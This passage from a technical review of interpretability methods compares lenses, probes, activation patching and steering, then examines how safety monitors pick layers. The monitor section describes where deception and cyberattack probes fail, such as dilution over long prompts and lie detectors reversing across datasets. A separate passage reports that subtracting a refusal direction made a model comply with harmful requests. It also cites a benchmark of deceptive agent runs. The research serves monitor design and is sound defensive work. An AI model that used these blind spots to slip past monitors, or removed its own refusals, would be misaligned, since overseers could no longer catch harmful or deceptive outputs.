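A lens might show "Mars" only because Mars correlates with what the model computes. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the activations. On two-step prompts, removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

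They also swapped concepts in prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They measured how much of the activation lay along the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions succeeded less often in all three models.

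Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, at the median, than swapping the answer. This supports the order that the J-lens shows, in which the animal comes before the number of legs. It also makes it less likely that the swap changed the answer directly, which could happen if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8".

Opus 4.5 correctly completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, after computing 21 and 42 as intermediate results. With the J-lens, 21 reaches the top rank at about 71% depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. To check these layers without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues changed each number in the model's activations. They took the average activation from prompts where the intermediate result had some other value, subtracted the average from prompts where it had its true value, and added the difference at one layer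 at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer at around 71% depth, changing 42 did so at around 79%, and changing 49 did so only in the last few layers.

This agreement depends on defining onset as first place in the ranking. All three numbers start to climb together soon after the first third of the model, so a looser threshold could give them nearly the same onset. The layer where 21 first appears also may not be the layer where the model adds 4 and 17. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the J-lens directions for those two numbers had almost no effect on the answer, which suggests that the first addition happens in a form the lens doesn't capture.

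### Noise, concepts and output

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise through about the first third of the model. From roughly 38% to 92% of the way through, they show concepts related to the task, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues based these boundaries on several measures, including how sharply the scores concentrate on a few words and how often the same word ranks first at neighboring positions. Both measures rise about a third of the way through and fall near the end, where next-token accuracy jumps. They acknowledge choosing the later boundary somewhat after the fact. Sampling only 25 layers also makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

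The noise in early layers could come from the lens rather than the model. Suppose an early layer encodes Mars only as the product ab of two features, a and b, that are each +1 or −1 equally often. The derivative of ab is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. Both average to zero, so the J-lens would show nothing at that layer, although a small MLP probe could recover the product. The other lenses don't resolve this, because at these depths the logit lens also gives noise and the tuned lens relies on its bias term.

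An experiment with blended words gives some independent support for a change near 38%, because its measurement doesn't require a lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They varied the mixture and measured where the resulting activation fell on the line between the activations for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% onward, it stayed close to one country's activation as the mixture changed, then switched abruptly to the other's. This switch sharpened gradually between about 21% and 42%, so 38% is better understood as the end of a gradual change than as a sudden start.

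In the same experiment, when the input was clearly one country, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers. For evenly mixed inputs, a country's name appeared only by 38% depth. A concept that the input names directly can therefore appear in the J-lens much earlier than one the model has to infer.

### Replications on other models

A 2026 replication on GPT-2 found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

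The first version of that J-lens used 30 texts, and increasing the number to 150 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, where activations can be unusually large, improved its average early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did far better.

This result conflicts less with the Sonnet 4.5 findings than it seems to, because the J-lens is also the worst of the three at predicting Sonnet's next token. The replication's second test, which measured how well each lens predicted the five tokens after the next one, is harder to dismiss. The J-lens did worse there too, even though its formula includes effects on later positions. But neither test measured whether a lens could reveal an unspoken intermediate concept, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Testing the lenses on two-step questions that GPT-2 can answer would be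 more direct. A separate replication on Qwen3.6-27B did reproduce J-lens findings, using a lens averaged over only 25 texts.

Results from models with image input are also mixed. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* tests the J-lens on GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter text-only model with an image adapter attached. From layer 12 onward, the J-lens scored "dog" above "grass" on the parts of an image that showed a dog. In the better-controlled comparison of dogs with cats, the J-lens distinguished the two from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50.

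GLM-5.2 has 78 layers, so layer 12 is about 15% of the way through and layer 50 about 64%. The logit lens becomes usable at a similar relative depth in GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, but the J-lens works much earlier in GLM-5.2. The tasks may explain the difference, since the image shows the dog directly, while Sonnet has to infer Mars. A linear probe on the adapter's output already separated objects from background with an AUROC of 0.96, and the model's own layers improved this by at most 0.03. The GLM-5.2 test was also easier, because the word had to beat only one rival instead of ranking first in the whole vocabulary. In addition, the J-lens for GLM-5.2 averaged its Jacobians over 23 images instead of ordinary text.

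Three smaller models, Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, showed no comparable early signal. With the J-lens, the distinction between dogs and cats was weak and faded with depth in the 8B and 14B models, and it appeared only in the last layers of the 4B model. The logit lens worked better than the J-lens in the late layers of all three. The models still named the animals in the pictures correctly, so they must have distinguished them somehow.

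Adding the J-lens direction for "cat" to the image positions of a dog picture made "cat" outscore "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials with GLM-5.2. In the Qwen models, the same kind of change altered at most 1 of 12 answers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* doesn't attribute this difference to model size, because the models also differ in family and training. Researchers need to check the J-lens on each new model before treating its failure to detect a concept at a layer as evidence that the layer doesn't encode it.

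### Concepts without a single token

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it has none for a word that spans several tokens. In Sonnet 4.5, "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A researcher who searches for the full word will miss it at every layer. On 126 prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens worked well for single-token concepts and much worse for those spanning several tokens.

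Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. They then averaged the activations at the end of those passages and computed

t_w = (C + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for word w, μ is the average over all words, C is the covariance matrix and λ is a small constant. This is nearly the LDA formula for a linear probe, with the label "the model is about to say w". It has a mathematical link to the J-lens as well. For normally distributed activations x and a smooth function g, Stein's lemma states that

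average of ∇g(x) = C⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is an average gradient, as in the J-lens, and the right side is a fitted direction, as in the template lens. If g is the probability of saying w, the two methods should roughly agree. In practice they differ, because real activations aren't normally distributed and the probability also depends on other token positions.

The template lens worked about equally well on words of any length, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the final answer too early. Switching to the template lens to detect "photosynthesis" can therefore also change what the onset marks, from the layer where the model becomes disposed to say the word to a layer where a linear map can predict it.

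### Properties a probe detects and the J-lens doesn't

Even a concept with its own token can be missing from the readout. Gurnee and colleagues trained difference-of-means probes for four properties, including verb tense and programming language, and removed the probes' components along the main J-lens directions. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Conversely, when they prompted the model to imagine that JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens but the probe's score for Python barely changed.

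A probe and a J-lens can give different onsets for the same concept because a probe detects properties of the text, such as the tense of its verbs, while the J-lens detects the model's disposition to name them. That disposition depends on the task. When the prompt asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage in the past tense, the model did so correctly, but "past" never appeared among the J-lens's top words. When the prompt asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage.

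The same happened with line lengths. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text and break its lines at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. In one passage, no numbers appeared in the J-lens during this task, but they appeared at 20 positions in the prompt when the model was asked for the length of a line. A J-lens sweep for "line length" would find a clear onset with the question but none with the continuation task, so two sweeps are comparable only if they use the same text and the same instruction.

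## Testing whether the model uses the concept at that layer

A probe or a lens can show that a layer's activations contain information about a concept. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. These experiments often identify different layers than probes do.

### Readable but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared networks trained on ordinary data with networks trained on the same amount of data in which every sentence was in the past tense, so that tense could not help the network choose an answer.

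Making tense useless in training barely changed how well probes predicted the tense of new sentences. For one recurrent network, probe accuracy was 82.8% when tense was useless and 82.9% otherwise. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

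In a second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, the right answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and probes detected it well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the answer, especially in networks with longer vectors. None of these networks were transformers, but *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes what probes can decode from what the model uses, in small transformers trained on nested brackets. Probes could decode all three variables it tested, but this did not establish that the models used them.

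### Three ways to intervene

A researcher can erase a concept from a layer, swap in activations from another input, or steer the model by adding the concept's direction. The swap of "spider" for "ant" along J-lens directions erased one concept and added the other.

| Intervention at layer N | If the output changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the concept | Later layers use something that the erasure removed | Later layers don't need it, or they recover it from what remains |
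| Swap activations | The swapped vectors carry a difference that affects the answer | These vectors don't carry that difference, or later layers get it from other positions |
| Add the direction | Later layers respond to this direction | The direction or strength was wrong, or later layers ignored or undid the change |

Successful steering shows that a researcher can control the model's output from layer N, but not that the model normally controls its output that way.

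### Erasing the concept

If w is the direction a probe has found, subtracting each vector's component along w erases it:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Once the direction a probe uses is removed, that probe gives every example the same score, but a new probe may find the concept along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used and trained another, repeating this until no probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

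The table shows their results at BERT's last layer, where each vector has 768 numbers and word prediction is 94% accurate before any directions are removed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasing (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
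| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing this information did not harm the model's predictions. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt the predictions much more than removing random directions did, so that information mattered. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because removing almost any 738 of the 768 directions would ruin the predictions.

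Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. This is weak evidence by itself, because they tested only six properties and removed very different numbers of directions for each. Phrase boundaries are a clearer counterexample to the assumption that probe accuracy indicates importance.

Elazar and colleagues also erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time and let the later layers run. When BERT could see the word it was predicting, erasing the tags at layer 11 reduced its accuracy the most, by 41 points, although probes could identify the tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer. When the word was hidden, erasing the tags reduced accuracy the most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes identified them accurately only toward the last layers.

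If erasing a concept at an early layer has little effect, later layers may have recovered it. With the words visible, erasing the tags at any of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy at later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when they were erased at higher layers. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers can rebuild the tags from information encoded nonlinearly.

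Removing hundreds of directions also destroys a lot of unrelated information. For a concept with two classes, removing the single direction μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the class averages, is enough. This makes the averages equal, so no linear probe can achieve a lower log loss than a constant guess. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two such methods for the erasing step.

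Deleting a logistic regression probe's direction, by contrast, usually leaves the averages different. *Refit the Probe* therefore recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting the result. In every pretrained model it tested, the layer where probes were most accurate differed from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

The features a probe detects can also be largely separate from those that determine the next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* identified the features in Gemma-2-2B that contribute to a toxicity probe's score and those that contribute to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut its score from 103 to 41 but never changed the top-ranked token. Removing those that contributed only to the token changed it every time and left the probe's score at 102. The separation was weaker for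 truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases. The test covers only one token, so the toxicity features could still affect the rest of a reply.

### Swapping activations

Activation patching can test a layer without first finding a direction for the concept. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the vector at one layer and position from one run into the other, and runs the later layers on the result. Marks and Tegmark used this method to choose the layer for their truth probes.

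Causal tracing is a version designed for facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores some of the original activations and measures how much of the probability returns:

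effect = p(Seattle | noise, restored activations) − p(Seattle | noise)

Researchers usually restore several neighboring layers at once, five in most of Hase and colleagues' experiments, so the method locates a range of layers.

The result of swapping activations depends on which positions are swapped. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) used swaps to test whether models that process speech use tone of voice. At the position where the model gives its answer, a swap at layer 1 had almost no effect, while a swap at layer 26 of a Qwen model shifted the answer in the expected direction. The null result at layer 1 is to be expected, because attention has had few layers in which to bring audio information to that position. Swapping all positions at the later layer also shifted the output, but less consistently.

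In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated wording, probing and swapping gave consistent results. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 5, and swapping activations changed the output most in layers 0 to 7. But the effect of swapping declined only slowly, from a KL divergence of about 6.5 in those layers to 5.4 at layer 22. If a swap covers every position, swapping layer 0 amounts to replacing the input, so a large early effect is guaranteed and is weak evidence of where the model encodes the concept.

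Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping only part of a vector can affect the model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant. For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes the concept as +1 or −1, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0, but later layers would change the answer if it rose. Two inputs with opposite values of the concept then have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the first to the second produces (0, 1), which changes the answer. Copying the whole vector produces (1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged.

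### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where causal tracing locates it. They used 652 facts about which GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, answers correctly. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one layer's MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer. They edited at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer.

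At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful on facts with larger tracing effects (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

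Tracing may show where the model carries information about a fact, while an edit at a different layer may override that information. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact at the edited layer.

### Steering at the most readable layer

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe works best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. The table uses the paper's layer numbers, which start at 0.

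| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

A separate classifier scored the joy in Qwen's output from 0 to 1. Adding the direction for joy at layer 27 raised the score by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and steering at four layers together raised it by 0.55. The effect at layer 18 was about seven times the effect at layer 27. Wang and colleagues emphasize a 26-fold gap, which compares steering at four layers with steering at layer 27 alone.

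The mismatch in Qwen also depends on choosing the layer where the probe's accuracy peaks. The probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, so a rule based on onset would have picked the best steering layer. MiniCPM is weak evidence either way, because even steering at four layers had almost no effect on joy.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found mixed results in diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in or revising many positions. In the model MDLM, probes worked best at layer 8, while steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, both worked best at the same layers.

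### Choosing a steering layer with a lens

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether a lens can find the best steering layer. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five families of prompts with one-token answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". In each family, Billa chose one target answer and subtracted the average activation on the other prompts from the average on prompts with that answer. Adding this difference to the activations on the other prompts should make the target answer more likely.

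Billa steered at every layer to find where steering worked best, then compared that layer with the one where each lens most often ranked the correct answer first. The percentages show the effect of steering at the lens's layer as a share of the effect at the best layer. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Task family | Best steering layer | Raw logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
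| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The raw lens matched or nearly matched the best layer in four families, and the tuned lens did so in one. Billa argues that this is because steering here pushes activations along the unembedding's direction for the answer, which is what the raw lens measures. The tuned lens also detects information that its learned matrix has to convert before the unembedding can read it.

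Logistic regression probes were poor predictors of the best layer for steering. They were over 93% accurate at every layer, but for sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best steering layer.

Much of the raw lens's success may be due to depth, since always steering at the second-to-last layer would have achieved at least 92% of the best effect in four families and 79% in geography. Some directions also came from very few target prompts, three for analogies and four for word transformations. There is better evidence that the lens predicts which concepts a researcher can steer at all. Across about two dozen concepts with two possible answers each, the lens's peak accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models.

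### Steering where the lens can't read the answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found directions that steer a model even when a lens can't read the answer at any layer. The study covers 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. It uses the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for 72 combinations of task and model.

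Nadaf averaged the activations from prompts with worked examples of a task, subtracted the average from prompts without examples, and added the difference to the activations from new prompts without examples. Steering counted as successful if the model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. The logit lens, applied without steering, counted as successful if the right token was among its top ten in more than 10% of cases at some layer.

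Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 combinations, only steering in 10, only the lens in 3, and neither in 1. The base version of Llama had one of the largest gaps between the two methods. Steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the right token was in the lens's top ten in at most 5.6% of cases.

To check whether the answer was present in a nonlinear form, Nadaf trained two-layer MLP probes on the unsteered activations, with control probes trained on shuffled labels. The MLPs recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. For capitals in Llama, the right token was in the MLP's top ten 40% of the time, 27 percentage points more than for the control. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it was there 91% of the time for the MLP and 35% for the control.

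In the other five combinations, the MLPs didn't clearly beat the controls. For object colors, the MLPs had the right token in their top ten at least 82% of the time in every model, but the controls did as well or better because there are so few colors to choose from.

Nadaf also tried a tuned lens, which made almost no difference. But this version could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it couldn't correct for layers that store the same information along different directions.

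Some of the gap may come from the scoring. A steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, usually five, while the lens was scored on whether it ranked the answer's first token in the top ten at the next position. The lens's best score for Llama's capitals came from layer 32, the last layer, where the lens gives the model's output, so the unsteered model rarely had the right token among its ten likeliest. After steering, the lens's score rose to at most 7.8%, which is hard to reconcile with 88% correct answers unless the answers often started later or Nadaf left the last layer out of this check. Scoring both methods on the same token of the same steered run would show whether the scoring explains part of the gap.

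### Why the layers differ

The best steering layers in these studies range from early to late, probably because the directions have different effects. Nadaf's directions specify a task that later layers still have to carry out, so steering often worked best at layers 2 to 8. Billa's specify a particular answer and can act almost directly on the output, so they worked best near the end. Wang and colleagues changed the tone of a whole passage, which worked best at layers in between.

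The layer that a probe picks can differ from the layer where the model uses a concept for several reasons:

- The concept may be readable before the model uses it, like parts of speech in BERT when the words are visible.
- The model may use the concept in a form that the probe misses, as BERT may do with parts of speech around layer 3 when the word is hidden.
- The concept may stay readable after the model has used it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion typically entered the logit lens's top 50 at layer 23, but probe accuracy kept rising until layer 27. Wang and colleagues suggest that by then the model had already settled on its next word, so steering came too late.

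### Damage and compensation

Interventions can produce activations that never occur in normal use. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa subtracted a direction associated with refusing requests. At a modest strength, the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused. At four times that strength, its replies degenerated into repetition. A changed output can therefore reflect general damage, so researchers compare it with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. This control is imperfect because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and disturbing a high-variance direction may do more damage regardless of what it encodes.

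Later layers can also cancel a change. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model's representation of happiness at a single layer. Probes detected the change there, but it disappeared within a few layers and had no effect on the output. Steering at a range of layers carried the change through to the output.

Two interventions at the same layer can give different results. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, adding a probe's direction had no effect at any strength tested, but swapping activations between sentences changed the model's behavior at particular layers. The first test alone would have suggested that the model doesn't use the information.

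## Choosing which layer to monitor for safety

Scientists sweep a model's layers to find where a concept first becomes readable, but that layer may be a poor choice for a safety monitor, which needs to catch as many harmful cases as possible in new text without raising too many false alarms. A probe can work at an early layer by detecting topic words, which harmless conversations also contain. Monitoring a layer near the end of the model, however, can leave too little time to act.

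How much a delay matters depends on what the monitor does in response. If an 80-layer model takes 40 milliseconds per token, moving the probe from layer 20 to layer 60 delays the alarm by about 20 milliseconds. That hardly matters if the monitor stops the reply or alerts a person. It matters more if the monitor has to change the activations, because a change at layer 60 has only 20 layers left to take effect. Waiting for a later token usually delays the alarm more than probing a later layer does. A probe that waits for the last token of a reply can't raise the alarm until the model has written the whole reply.

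### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A monitor flags every case that scores above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one, usually with a very low FPR.

Two layers with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in how well a monitor works on them. Suppose that at layer A, 80% of harmful cases score above every harmless one, and the other 20% have the same score distribution as harmless cases. The AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. At layer B, 10% of harmless cases score above every harmful one, and the other 90% score below all of them, so the AUROC is also 0.9. At an FPR of 1%, a probe on layer A catches about 80% of harmful cases, while one on layer B catches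 none.

Real monitors show a similar gap between the two measures. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on new datasets, but at an FPR of 1% the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they used as a monitor detected 55%.

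Harmful cases are also usually rare. If 100 out of a million conversations were high-stakes, this probe would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe couldn't work alone where false alarms affect users directly. They suggest using it as a low-compute first filter that passes doubtful cases to a language model.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, shows how quickly detection can fall when fewer false alarms are allowed. Its probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe read layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed transcripts written by Gemini. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in the transcript, not in Gemini's activations.

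### How published monitors chose their layers

McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They chose it by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. In a later run, accuracy peaked at layer 30 and then declined slowly, so the exact layer made little difference on that data.

But all of that data was synthetic text written by GPT-4o. The test data included medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The high AUROC on these datasets shows that layer 31 works for them, but not that it is the best layer. The cross-validation also used a probe that averages over all tokens, while most of the later experiments used one that learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The two designs could favor different layers.

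Deception probes show more clearly how a layer chosen on one dataset can fail on another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, averaging the token scores in each response. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares ten lie probes on Llama-3.3-70B, including three based on the 2025 work. The chosen layers range from 18 to 36, counting from 0, all in the first half of the model.

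The standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 for RepE and SD, two of the three Goldowsky-Dill probes. These layers did poorly on most tests, so the paper instead used layers chosen on role-play data. The table shows the AUROC on five tests. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies.

| Probe | Layer | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
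| RepE | 4 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| RepE | 22 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| SD | 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| SD | 36 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The deeper layers don't do much better on average. The RepE probe averages 0.54 at layer 4 and 0.52 at layer 22, and the SD probe averages 0.43 at layer 5 and 0.49 at layer 36. Scores on individual tests are further from 0.5 at the deeper layers, so the probes separate lies from honest answers more strongly there, but in opposite directions on different tests. At layer 36, the SD probe is nearly perfect on one test and exactly backwards on another. Reversing the probe's output can't fix this, because the kind of lie isn't known in advance. Improving the training data is more promising than choosing another layer.

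*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) found that changing only the layer can reverse a probe's ranking of lies and honest answers. On the HP-KR dataset, a lie probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. At layer 40, the lies mostly scored higher than the honest answers, but none of the dataset's 139 lies scored high enough to be flagged at the benchmark's threshold.

With the same training recipe, the average AUROC over five datasets was 0.682 at layer 20 and 0.778 at layer 40. A different direction at layer 40, built by contrasting ten roles that the model could play, raised the average to 0.899. Changing the training data therefore helped about as much as changing the layer. Some of the second gain is doubtful, because on HP-KR the new direction did no better than random controls and tracked the wording of denials.

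### Combining the tokens of a conversation

A monitor has to combine the scores of many tokens into one decision. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how the method of combining scores affected probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts, but some test prompts were close to a million tokens long.

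The simplest probe averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose 100 relevant tokens each score +10 and all others score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no relevant tokens.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but raises more false alarms on long text. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off an alarm about 59% of the time.

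Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise. Their probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and then takes the highest of these averages. The table compares this probe with other designs, with values in percent.

| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attack requests missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attack requests missed |
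|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 1.05 | 13.69 | 0.5 | 99.13 |
| Attention, weighted average | 0.3 | 9.98 | 0.0 | 87.88 |
| Attention, highest scores | 1.88 | 8.35 | 43.97 | 0.0 |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 8.58 | 1.23 | 3.03 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 9.40 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

The attention probe and the ten-token-window probe perform almost equally well on short prompts, but on long prompts the attention probe misses 88% of attack requests, while the window probe misses 3%. Training on long prompts also works, but it required 22 times the resources.

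McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining tokens and got a different ranking. Averaging over the whole conversation worked best, with or without learned weights, and reading only the last token did consistently poorly. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. But a request for help with an attack may take up only one sentence. The best way to combine tokens therefore depends on what the monitor has to detect, and a layer sweep should use the same method as the finished monitor.

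### Transfer as a selection rule

Researchers usually choose a layer using validation data that resembles the training data. Bhandari and colleagues tested how well such a choice works on other datasets. For each model and type of probe, they picked the layer with the highest AUROC on validation questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. They then applied the same probe at the same layer to HaluEval and PopQA without retraining. The table shows the test AUROC for MLP probes and for LDA, the best linear method on TriviaQA.

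| Model | Probe | Layer | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MLP | 14 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | LDA | 14 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MLP | 14 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LDA | 16 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MLP | 20 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LDA | 11 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The MLP did better than LDA in five of the six transfer tests, so its extra capacity mostly captured something that carries over to new questions. In Qwen, however, the MLP led by 0.10 on TriviaQA but trailed by 0.02 on PopQA. The two Qwen probes read different layers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the probe or the layer caused the reversal. Testing both probes at both layers would separate the two effects.

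Choosing a probe by its TriviaQA score alone can discard the best option. Difference of means was the weakest Qwen probe on TriviaQA, but its AUROC on PopQA was 0.67, ten points above the MLP's.

Bhandari and colleagues also compressed Gemma's activations from 2,304 dimensions to 64 before training the MLP. The compressed probe kept 85% of the original's above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. Someone who checked only the first two datasets could think compression barely reduced the probe's performance.

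The token position should be tested in the same way. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and applied these probes at that word. When they applied the probes at the end of the answer instead, the Gemma probe still worked well, the Llama probe was close to chance, and the Qwen probe had no significant signal. A monitor based on the Llama or Qwen probe would therefore also have to append "True" or "False" during deployment.

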